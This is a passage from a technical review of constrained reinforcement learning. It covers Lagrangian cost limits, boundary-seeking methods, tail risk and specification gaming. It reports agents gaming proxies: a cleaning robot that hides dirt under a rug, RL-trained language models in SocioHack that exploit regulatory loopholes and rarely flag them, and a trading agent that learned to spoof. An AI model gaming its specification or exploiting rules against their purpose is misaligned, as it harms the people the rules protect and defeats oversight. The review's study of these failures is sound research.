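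A neural network changes gradually, so its cost swings more smoothly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the swings to the multiplier's update rule, which adds up past violations, a method known as integral control. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe how the multiplier falls once the policy is within the limit, so that the reward dominates again and the policy moves back out. They suggest that the networks that estimate future reward also contribute to the swings, because these networks learn mostly from behaviour outside or near the limit and may be unreliable when the policy moves inside it.

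Better estimates of the cost would not remove the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier stays at zero while the mean cost is within the limit and jumps to its positive extreme only after a violation.

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation and damps the swings. The other responds to a rise in cost since the last update, so the multiplier can rise before the cost reaches the limit. They tested the method on simulated robots that must reach goals without touching hazards. For a four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the swings at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 and kept returns high. Speeding up the ordinary update also removed the swings, but it lowered the return because the multiplier jumped between extremes.

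Newer methods refine the correction. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) scales it to how steeply the cost changes with the policy, because a correction that suits a flat region overshoots in a steep one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary update and Stooke and colleagues' version are both special cases of this method.

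These controllers can reduce violations during training, but they do not leave the spare room that policy A had. They use the recorded cost to enforce the limit as written, so a well-damped controller would settle at a recorded cost of 25 and a true cost of 31.25. The ordinary update also does not depend on how the cost is spread over episodes, since policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, as Tetteh and Fleming note.

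### Steering straight for the limit

Fan and colleagues drop the learned multiplier and steer the policy towards the limit directly. Write $g_r$ and $g_c$ for the gradients of return and cost, meaning the directions in the network's parameters that raise each one fastest, and $\delta = J_C - d$ for the distance from the limit. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, their boundary-seeking policy gradient moves the parameters along

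$$\left(g_r - \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c\right) - \eta\,\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|},$$

where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the pull towards the limit. The bracket removes from the reward gradient the part that would change the cost, so a small step along it raises the return at constant cost. The last term lowers the cost when the policy is over budget and raises it when the policy is under. With exact gradients, suitably shrinking steps and a cost gradient that never vanishes, the cost converges to the limit from either side. This guarantee does not cover the practical version, which estimates the gradients and the distance from samples.

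Fan and colleagues tested the practical version on one task from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In it, a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. They compared the new method with CRPO, which switches between raising reward and cutting cost depending on whether the policy is within the limit, and ESPO, which combines the two gradients according to how they interact. The new method had the highest return and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. The results are shown only as training curves, and Fan and colleagues caution that one task does not establish a general ranking. They also left out Stooke and colleagues' method, which would have been a more natural comparison for holding a cost at a set level.

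The two weaker methods had an unplanned margin. In the example, a method that stops at a recorded cost of 18 has a true cost of 22.5 and is safe by luck. A better optimiser that uses the whole budget removes that margin, much as the larger networks did on the highway.

The pull towards the limit persists even when extra cost doesn't raise the return. Suppose the best policy costs 15 and the limit is 25. An ordinary multiplier falls to zero, and the policy can stay at 15. If the conditions of Fan and colleagues' convergence result hold, their method still takes the cost to 25, so the robot does more harm without earning a higher return. Their main diagnostic, the absolute distance between cost and limit, has the same flaw, because a policy 10 under the limit scores no better than one 10 over. They do warn that this distance is no substitute for measuring the return.

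### What the limit was for

The meaning of the limit determines whether using the whole budget is a fault. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must complete its mission before its battery runs down. If leftover charge has no value, a policy that uses the whole battery to get more done is better.

But no designer wants a robot to use up an allowance of collisions with people. Wagner and colleagues argue that where any violation is catastrophic, a limit above zero misstates the aim and turns part of the problem specification into a tuning setting for the algorithm. They report that the level of violation needed for learning to progress is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a box-pushing task and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. Researchers commonly use a limit of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium. A limit chosen because training works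 with it, or because other papers use it, is a poor guide to how much harm anyone would accept, so an agent that uses all of it is gaming the specification.

A safety margin can also be missing because each person involved assumes that another has provided it. Stooke and colleagues treat the limit as a level that the system should maintain, and remark that some violations may be tolerable because the limit may already include a margin. But the person who chose the limit may have included no margin, assuming that the robot would stay well below it.

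Wagner and colleagues trained four existing methods with a safety budget of 0 and again with a budget of 15, and counted the episodes with no violations. TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO use a multiplier, while CPO and C-TRPO try to keep each update within the budget. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot earns reward for circling fast near the edge of a permitted area. In Swimmer Velocity, a swimming robot moves forward under a speed limit.

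| Method | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Swimmer, limit 0 | Swimmer, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 44% | 33% | 0% |
| RCPO | 90% | 61% | 67% | 0% |
| CPO | 99% | 54% | 99% | 0.1% |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 69% | 97% | 0.9% |

With an allowance of 15, almost every swimming episode included a violation. The figures are averages over five training runs, and some results vary widely between runs, but the direction is the same in every row.

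Wagner and colleagues say that the larger budget brought little extra reward on these easier tasks, but their figures are more mixed. They also report an average return that counts any episode with a violation as zero. On Car Circle, the larger budget lowered this return from 11 to 6.8 for TRPO-Lagrangian and from 10 to 9.4 for RCPO. Even with this heavy penalty for violations, the larger budget raised the return from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO.

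A limit of zero is the correct aim but is hard to train with. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. On the harder navigation tasks, CPO and C-TRPO had negative average returns at a limit of zero, and no method came close to perfect safety. Wagner and colleagues' own method requires each update to achieve a fixed share, normally 75 percent, of the largest cost reduction available within a small step, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. It avoided violations in 99 percent of Car Circle episodes, but in only 68 percent of episodes on the harder task of driving a simple robot to a goal.

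### Tightening the limit

A milder remedy is to train against a limit below the real one. If the designers in the example know that the sensor records 80 percent of the true cost, they can train with a limit of 20. The best mixture then puts a weight of 0.2 on policy B and has a return of 14 and a true cost of exactly 25. The margin lowers the return by 2, or 0.4 for each of the 5 units of budget given up.

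This works because the designers know the size of the error and it is the same for every policy. Suppose instead that the sensor records all of A's cost but only half of B's, so B's true cost is 120. At a limit of 20, the best mixture has a true cost of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 120 = 32$, so the margin is too small. Or suppose a policy C has a return of 30, a recorded cost of 10 and a true cost of 60, because it does most of its damage where the sensor doesn't record it. C meets every limit that A meets, so tightening the limit cannot exclude C without also excluding A.

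Research on safety margins mostly addresses a different problem, the errors an agent makes while it is still learning. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, object to the usual way of adding up violations, which lets cautious episodes cancel out harmful ones. In the ten-update cycle described earlier, the three policies with a safety cost of 60 exceed the limit by 105 in total and the seven with a safety cost of 10 fall short of it by 105, so the usual sum is zero. Zuo and colleagues count only the excesses, so each cycle adds 105.

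The algorithm keeps this stricter total nearly constant however long training runs, provided that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. It starts with a wide margin and narrows it as the agent learns about its environment. Swings in cost can still exceed the margin, so the algorithm also damps them by favouring more random policies and penalising large multipliers. Because the margin shrinks towards zero, the final policy approaches the original limit. The method protects against the agent's errors in estimating costs, but not against the designers' errors in choosing what to count or where to set the limit.

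*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar dependence explicit. It tightens a limit on the estimated cost of individual actions, and its guarantee assumes that the estimates rank actions by their real risk, up to a bounded error, which is not true for Policy C.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment in which a robot can do what policy C does, and tested whether a constraint could stop it. The robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy is the number of cells that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward is the number of pieces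 delivered to the bin.

After 500 episodes of training on the sensor reading, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, yet scored 23 out of 24. Osei then subtracted 2 from the training reward for each piece covered, and another 2 if the robot was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. After 800 episodes of training on this reward, a second robot also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

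Osei chose the cost to measure exactly the gap between proxy and true reward. A piece of dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in three ways.

| What the robot does | Gain in sensor reading | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the dirt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the gain in the sensor reading equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for a whole episode. If a hard cap kept the cost at or below $K$, the true reward would be at most $K$ below the sensor gain. Osei proved this but trained with a fixed penalty and no cap. A cap above zero would also encourage boundary seeking, because a robot allowed to cover one piece of dirt can save a trip to the bin by doing so.

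The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty alone taught the robot to clean. Half of each training batch for the second robot came from demonstrations of honest delivery, which the first robot never received. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards the first robot's level. The rug penalty probably stopped the hiding, while the demonstrations taught delivery. The second robot still had a cost of 1 for a piece it picked up and never delivered, although Osei says its final policy doesn't abandon pieces this way.

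The scores are also inconsistent. Both robots started from the same layout and ended with the same reading, so their gains should be equal, but Osei's check of the accounting uses a gain of 2 for the first robot and 3 for the second. The difference between zero and two deliveries does not depend on these gains, but it comes from one layout and one evaluation of each robot.

The accounting also explains why the penalty fits so well. Subtracting twice the cost from the sensor gain leaves the true reward minus the cost. Apart from some extra guidance for navigation, the second robot therefore trained on the true objective plus a penalty for cheating. Osei could do this because the environment had two known loopholes and the program recorded each use of them, but a designer who has not thought of the rug cannot write that constraint.

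## Language models under written rules: compliance that defeats the purpose

Unlike Osei, legislators write rules for people who will look for loopholes that nobody has listed. If a government funds schools by graduation rate, for example, a school can raise its rate by pushing out weak pupils before they fail. The school breaks no rule, but the pupils the government most wanted to help lose their places.

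A regulation resembles a reward function because it attaches consequences to things that an official can measure. It has thresholds, such as the number of seats at which an aircraft needs a different certificate, and exceptions that change the consequences of an act. These measurable outcomes and limits form the proxy objective. The true objective is the regulation's purpose, which the text usually states only in part.

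### Seventy-two rule systems

SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems that appeared in June 2026, tests whether reinforcement learning leads language models to exploit such gaps. Thirty-two historical systems reconstruct real rules as they stood before later amendments, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy, airline tickets and the American basketball salary cap. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes of ten general types, including the school's trick. The language model GPT-5.1 generated them from a hand-written example, and people checked the results. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each synthetic system as a fictional one with the same points, actions and consequences but a new setting, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance.

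In each system, the model reads a description of its role, the current constraints and a list of what earns or loses points. The instructions tell it to aim for a high score and do not mention loopholes. It answers with a plan in prose. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides which actions from a fixed list the plan contains, predicts their results using rules the first model cannot see, and adds up the points. In the airline system, each dollar saved on the fare earns one point and reaching the destination earns 50.

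The points are the training reward. When the model finds a loophole, Gemini writes a new constraint to close it, and the model has to plan around that constraint in later rounds. In the main experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for ten rounds in each system and wrote six plans per round.

The model never has access to the real amendments. After training, Gemini compares the model's plans with each amendment and judges whether a plan exploits the loophole that the amendment closed. Recall is the share of amendments matched by at least one plan, and precision is the share of plans that match an amendment. On the historical systems, the trained model's recall was 61.25 percent. Four smaller models trained the same way had recall of 46 to 52 percent and precision of 86 to 93 percent.

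Gemini's matching agreed with human judgements on 93 of the 100 pairs of plan and amendment that the researchers checked, but some matches are generous. A single airline plan matched nine of the ten real amendments, partly because it advised travellers to compare fuel surcharges. The researchers count this as exploiting a gap in how airlines audit surcharges, although most travellers would consider it comparison shopping.

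### From rule to exploit to patch

One historical system reconstructs the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 US law meant to bring cheap generic drugs to market sooner while protecting patents. When a brand-name company sues a generic competitor over a patent, the lawsuit can delay approval of the generic drug for 30 months while the courts settle the dispute. Brand-name companies found they could start a new delay each time by suing over another patent. Each lawsuit followed the rules, but together they kept out the generic drugs the law was meant to let in. In 2003 Congress limited each generic application to a single 30-month delay.

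Settlements were another loophole. A brand-name company could end its lawsuit by paying the competitor to stay off the market for some years. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals could be challenged under competition law.

The simulated version followed the same steps in the same order. The first new constraint limited repeated delays, and the next ones capped the payments and delays in settlements. Later constraints restricted minor reformulations that extend a monopoly, as bills before Congress would. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds, the model found 64 distinct loopholes in this system and Gemini added 58 constraints. The highest score came in round 12, but the model kept finding loopholes afterwards. Many of the later plans reworded an old mechanism to fit the new constraints, because Gemini had often banned the visible way of earning points without banning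 the mechanism behind it.

### Discovery or memory?

These reforms are on the public record, so the models' training data probably included accounts of them. A model that proposes a second 30-month delay may be reproducing what drug companies did in the 1990s. The matching order of the patches is even weaker evidence, since Gemini wrote the patches and its training data may have included the same history. The researchers call the matching order only a tendency.

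They built the fictional systems to test for this. The table compares recall, in percent, for the trained model and for three methods that search for plans without changing the model.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
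| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

The models can find a loophole without familiar names. The trained model's recall hardly changes from the synthetic to the fictional systems, and the other methods' recall rises. If the models depended on memories of real institutions, their recall should fall when the institutions become imaginary.

That does not show where the historical score comes from, because the fictional systems are rewrites of the synthetic ones. No historical system, such as the Hatch-Waxman Act, was moved to a fictional setting to test whether the model would still find the repeated delays. The planted loopholes also follow patterns from published work on how institutions fail. A model trained on accounts of schools removing weak pupils may recognise the same trick in a magical academy, which takes more than recalling a statute but less than discovering a new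 kind of loophole.

The results in the table also limit how much the researchers can credit to training. Independent samples from the untrained model already anticipate more than half of the historical amendments, and on the fictional systems they beat reinforcement learning by more than eight points. A transfer test gives better evidence that training had an effect. A model trained only on the historical systems did better on the synthetic and fictional ones than models trained on those directly, by more than 15 points at its best checkpoint. Knowledge of American drug law would not help with the rules of a fictional magical academy, so the model seems to have learned something general about searching rules. However, the margin is inflated because it comes from the best of several checkpoints.

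A harder test would use loopholes that nobody had written down. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, describes a benchmark by Sadler and Sherburn in which a "legal zero-day" must be a new discovery about the law, with immediate effects that are slow to repair. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find many vulnerabilities in German law, none of them previously recorded as far as they know. This is evidence that the models were not just recalling known loopholes, although the researchers were deliberately looking for loopholes, and no court has ruled on whether the exploits would work.

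The plans might also exploit Gemini's habits as a scorer rather than the rules. To check, the researchers showed the Qwen model 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan in each pair would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. This result is only mildly reassuring, because training can push a model towards whatever a scorer favours without making it able to predict the scores when asked.

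### A trading agent that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained an agent to trade a single stock in a simulated market. The agent had read nothing, so it couldn't be remembering a loophole from text. Its only inputs were the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it held shares and had unfilled orders, and it learned which action earned the most reward in each situation. The reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange.

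The agent learned to spoof, or place orders to mislead other traders. It bought shares and then placed bids slightly below the market price. High-frequency traders, who predict prices from the list of waiting orders, took the bids for real demand and pushed the price up. The agent then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, had already used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof, but Byrd wanted to know whether an honest developer could produce a spoofer by accident.

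American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd therefore suggests that a program that spoofs without anyone intending it may not break the law, even though it does the harm the law exists to prevent. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* that a language model must recognise an ambiguity before it can exploit it. The trading agent, by contrast, had no rule to interpret and needed only a reward that did not account for deception.

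Nobody told the agent to spoof, but Byrd gave it all the necessary actions, filled the market with traders it could mislead, and checked beforehand that a hand-written spoofing strategy made money. The result shows that profit alone can lead an agent to an available exploit, but not that the agent would have found one in a real market.

To train the behaviour out, Byrd first built a detector, a neural network that learned to recognise spoofing from the actions of a hand-written spoofer. It reads a sequence of 20 actions and returns a value $\Theta$ between 0 and 1. One remedy shrinks the reward $r$ for a profitable sale to

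$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta),$$

so a profit of $1,000 counts as only $100 when the detector returns 0.9. The other remedy makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing. The table gives average results per simulated market day, in dollars.

| Agent | Detector reading | Agent's profit | High-frequency traders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
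| Unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Adjusted choice of actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two agents make good profits without learning to spoof, and expected them to out-earn the restricted agent because they have more actions to choose from. The final column casts some doubt on that conclusion, because high-frequency traders, whom spoofing particularly harms, still lose nearly 50 times as much to these agents as to the one that cannot spoof. Adjusting the choice of actions cut the detector reading by 94 percent but the agent's profit by only 65 percent. The agents may be spoofing less often, or misleading traders in ways that the detector doesn't recognise. The version of the detector that Byrd selected uses only whether each action places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell,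 so it ignores price and size.

The same detector guided the training and measured its success, so the detector was part of the proxy objective. Byrd acknowledges that such guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. An independent measure, such as the other traders' losses, would be a better check.

### Why a stricter budget would not help

The best permitted policy for a robot usually uses its whole safety budget. Its designers allowed this, so they can object only to the amount. By contrast, legislators who allowed one 30-month delay while a court heard a patent case would reject a chain of such delays once they saw its purpose. Some written rules do invite ordinary boundary seeking. In one SocioHack system, certification rules changed at 30 seats, and one plan was to build a whole regional fleet from 19-seat aircraft. Moving that threshold might help, but no threshold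 can separate a sincere patent lawsuit from a tactical one.

Larger penalties did little in SocioHack for a similar reason. When the researchers multiplied every penalty in the historical systems by factors from 0 to 20, heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but left recall almost unchanged. A penalty applies only to events on the scoring list, such as the suspension of an account, so a plan that avoids those events incurs no penalty, however large the multiplier.

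Penalising KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point did not help either. In three of the systems, average recall was 0.70 with no defence and between 0.67 and 0.73 with a penalty. Such penalties worked better for Laidlaw and colleagues in traffic because their base policy drove like an ordinary person, whereas the base policy here is a language model that already proposes many of the loopholes.

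Having designers review plans and their results is more promising than setting a stricter numerical limit, because designers can catch acts they would reject on sight. The models themselves are poor reviewers. The trained model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found when asked to assess its own plans. It often refused when asked outright to hack a system, but almost never when given the same system with a scoring list and asked for a high score.

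Whether a plan counts as gaming also depends on who judges it. Suppose a traveller asks a model for the lowest fare, and it suggests booking a cheap connecting flight and getting off at the stopover. The airline would reject this plan because it games the airline's rules, but the traveller might be delighted because it serves them well.

The researchers whom Schneier quotes say that in real legal systems, courts deal with most exploits by interpreting the rules. SocioHack has no court that can consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording before points are awarded, so it probably overstates how well many of these plans would work. But courts can be slow. The Supreme Court ruled on drug settlements 29 years after the Hatch-Waxman Act.

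## Robots within budget on average and far over it in their worst episodes

The rules in SocioHack failed because they left out harms that mattered. A safety budget can cover the right harm and still allow very harmful episodes, because the usual constraint limits only the average harm across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured how bad those episodes get with trained robots, then tried several ways of preventing them.

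Tetteh and Fleming began with five standard algorithms. SAC-, PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian use a multiplier to enforce a limit on mean cost, while CPO and FOCOPS enforce the same limit through other kinds of update. They used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1 a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation adds one unit of cost for every step it lasts, and the budget is 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout.

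The table shows the nine combinations they report, averaged over one to four training runs. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Algorithm and task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
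| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The worst 10% of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine rows also exceed the ordinary limit on mean cost. The three policies with the highest returns on PointGoal1 have costs of about 40 even in their better episodes, so their high costs are not confined to the tail.

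CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest example of a hidden tail. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its worst ten episodes average 139 and account for nearly three quarters of its total cost. Its return is also only about a ninth of the leaders', so a designer might reject it without looking at the tail. Because 19 is an average over three training runs, some of those runs may have been over budget.

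### What a limit on the mean leaves open

Policies with the same mean cost produce the same Lagrange multiplier, which penalises every unit of cost equally. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode therefore receives the same average penalty as one with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and zero in the rest. Training favours whichever has the higher return, even if the difference is tiny.

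The mean puts some limit on the tail. Costs are never negative, so the worst 10% of episodes cannot average more than ten times the overall mean. If a policy's mean cost is within a budget of 25, its worst-10% cost is therefore at most 250. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove a version of this bound that allows for errors in the estimated costs in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. The three largest tails in the table are all above 250, so the policies that produced them must have exceeded the mean limit. Ordinary reporting would already have marked the policy with a tail of 18.2 times the budget as unsafe.

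Tetteh and Fleming's later tests on PointPush1, a box-pushing task, come close to the theoretical worst case. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-10% cost of 76. One of their own methods had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-10% cost of 204, so nearly all of its cost fell in a tenth of the episodes. Neither robot earned any meaningful return.

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained 175 policies, using seven algorithms on five tasks, and found 18 that met the limit on average but exceeded it in their worst 5% of episodes. This gives only a rough idea of how common hidden tails are, because they tested each policy on 20 episodes, so the "worst 5%" is a single episode. They also replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial one, a small penalty for large actions plus an occasional spike, so the proportion may not hold for real hazards.

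### Four ways of tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four remedies, mostly on PointGoal1.

Feasibility gating uses an extra network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. Its training target in each state is the larger of the current violation and the discounted prediction for the next state, so a single future violation is enough to raise the target. In the simplest version, the policy pursues reward where the prediction is low, and elsewhere it tries only to reduce the predicted violation.

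Another remedy adds the remaining budget to what the robot observes. The fraction left, $z_t$, starts at 1 and falls with each cost:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}.$$

Once the remaining budget drops below zero, a penalty replaces the task reward. This switch can change the robot's behaviour in the middle of a bad episode, whereas a multiplier changes only between batches of episodes.

The tail-driven multiplier penalises cost in the usual way but adjusts the penalty's weight according to the ten most recent training episodes. One version uses the worst 10% of them, which is the single episode with the highest cost. Another uses their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

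The last remedy changes the cost prediction itself. For each state and action, a network predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, from the mildest outcomes to the most severe, and training penalises the policy for the average of the highest ones. In principle, this lets the robot be cautious near hazards without being overcautious everywhere else.

All four remedies failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened, return fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tried only the last two remedies, this cost stayed between 200 and 420. The evidence covers 38 settings, but with only one training run for each, and only 17 results on PointGoal1, including one for an unconstrained robot, are based on the standard 100-episode test.

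Tetteh and Fleming suggest, but did not test, that the hazards lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so that even a penalty tied to particular states suppresses useful behaviour. This would explain the loss of return, but not why the worst episodes stayed far over budget. They probably did because a robot that has stopped pursuing its goals can still drift into a hazard and add one unit of cost for every step it stays there. Tetteh and Fleming's plots of individual episodes fit this explanation, since the navigation episodes with the highest cost accumulate violations over long stretches. The penalties may have taught the robots to avoid travelling but not to leave a hazard once in it.

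### Speed limits are easier

The results were very different for simulated robots that run forward and incur one unit of cost for each step above a speed limit. The next table compares SAC-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's method, on four running tasks and four navigation tasks. Each figure is the average of three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Worst 10% | OQ-SAC: return | Worst 10% |
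|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1,164 | 97 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Ant | 2,909 | 6.1 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,273 | 6.8 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 | −0.2 | 475 | 4.6 | 358 |
| PointButton1 | −2.6 | 245 | 1.2 | 397 |
| CarButton1 | −0.3 | 331 | −0.7 | 468 |
| PointPush1 | 0.0 | 76 | −0.1 | 204 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within budget in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of the five on Walker2d. It penalises the average of the four highest of 16 predicted cost quantiles, or the worst 25% of predicted outcomes. While collecting data, it also uses optimistic estimates of reward and cost to adjust each action. The multiplier is fixed in advance for each task.

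Neither the tail penalty nor the shift in actions turned out to be necessary. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with a penalty on mean cost and, in a separate test, removed the shift in actions. Both versions stayed within budget in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper both had higher returns than the full method. A plain safety margin could also work. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on Hopper with a limit of 5 instead of 25, had a safe tail and a return of 1,319, though this was a single run.

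Keeping the mean cost a margin below the budget can also bring the worst episodes within budget here, because a running robot largely controls its own cost. If it learns to stay just below the speed limit, it incurs no cost in any episode. A robot on a navigation task, however, faces a new arrangement of hazards each time, so a habit that is safe in most layouts may be disastrous in a few.

### Must safe episodes be frequent and rewarding?

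Tetteh and Fleming argue that a designer can control the tail when the robot reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. In a 200-episode test, OQ-SAC had high returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and stayed within budget in every episode on the first and 99.5 percent of episodes on the second. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of all episodes were both safe and high in return.

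It is partly true by definition that successful policies have frequent, rewarding safe episodes, so observing this adds little to knowing that they succeeded. If ten or more episodes out of 100 go over budget, the ten worst all do, and so does their average. Keeping that average within budget therefore requires at least 91 episodes within budget. If the policy must also keep a high mean return, most of that return has to come from those same episodes.

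The explanation would be more useful if a designer could apply it before choosing a remedy, but Tetteh and Fleming's data offer little evidence that this is possible. In a representative SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, 85 of 200 episodes exceeded ten times the budget, compared with 6 of 200 on PointButton1. HalfCheetah looked harder by this measure, yet it was the task that several methods solved. The shape of the cost distribution may be a better clue. Costs on PointButton1 were spread out, whereas HalfCheetah's episodes formed separate low-cost and high-cost groups, perhaps because the robot tended to run either below the limit or above it.

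Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training OQ-SAC once for each setting.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one, four and eight hazards, the robot earned as much in safe episodes as in others, but safe episodes became rarer and the cost tail grew as hazards were added. The robot with two hazards had the most safe episodes but still failed, because its six unsafe episodes had an average cost of at least 177. Its return was slightly negative, as expected if it ignored its goals and occasionally got stuck in a hazard. None of the five settings had a safe tail. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for two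 hazards could be an accident of training.

At least one method controlled the tail on every running task, but none did on any navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could be the cause. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, provide evidence that separates these possible causes. Their method compares the costs of recent episodes with a distribution that the designers consider acceptable. If the two are close enough, the next update raises reward. Otherwise it only reduces cost. They trained it on four navigation tasks with the same budget of 25, using six runs per task, and recorded the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training.

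| Task | CPO: within budget | Return in those | SteinGate: within budget | Return in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26% | 19.2 | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 26% | 22.9 | 99.8% | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 78% | 47.2 | 99.2% | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 58% | 18.2 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

On the two circling tasks, where a robot follows a set path inside a permitted area, almost every episode stayed within budget with little loss of return. On the two goal tasks, return in safe episodes fell by about half. This supports Tetteh and Fleming's explanation better than their own experiments do. CPO's safe episodes earned good returns on all four tasks, but they were common only on the circling tasks, where greater safety reduced return only slightly. The circle is also more predictable than a series of newly drawn goals, which could explain both why safe episodes were common there and why return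 fell so little.

The result for PointGoal1 also suggests that Tetteh and Fleming's failures there were avoidable. Chemingui and colleagues trained for ten million steps, ten times as many as Tetteh and Fleming. But the share of episodes within budget does not show how far the others go over. Suppose 1.3 percent of episodes go over and the rest of the worst tenth have a cost of 10 each. The worst-10% cost is then within budget only if the episodes that go over have an average cost below about 125. SteinGate's comparison treats small and large excesses alike because it caps recorded costs at the budget. The cost-reducing updates can still lower the cost of bad episodes, but they run only when the comparison fails.

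### The price of aiming at the tail

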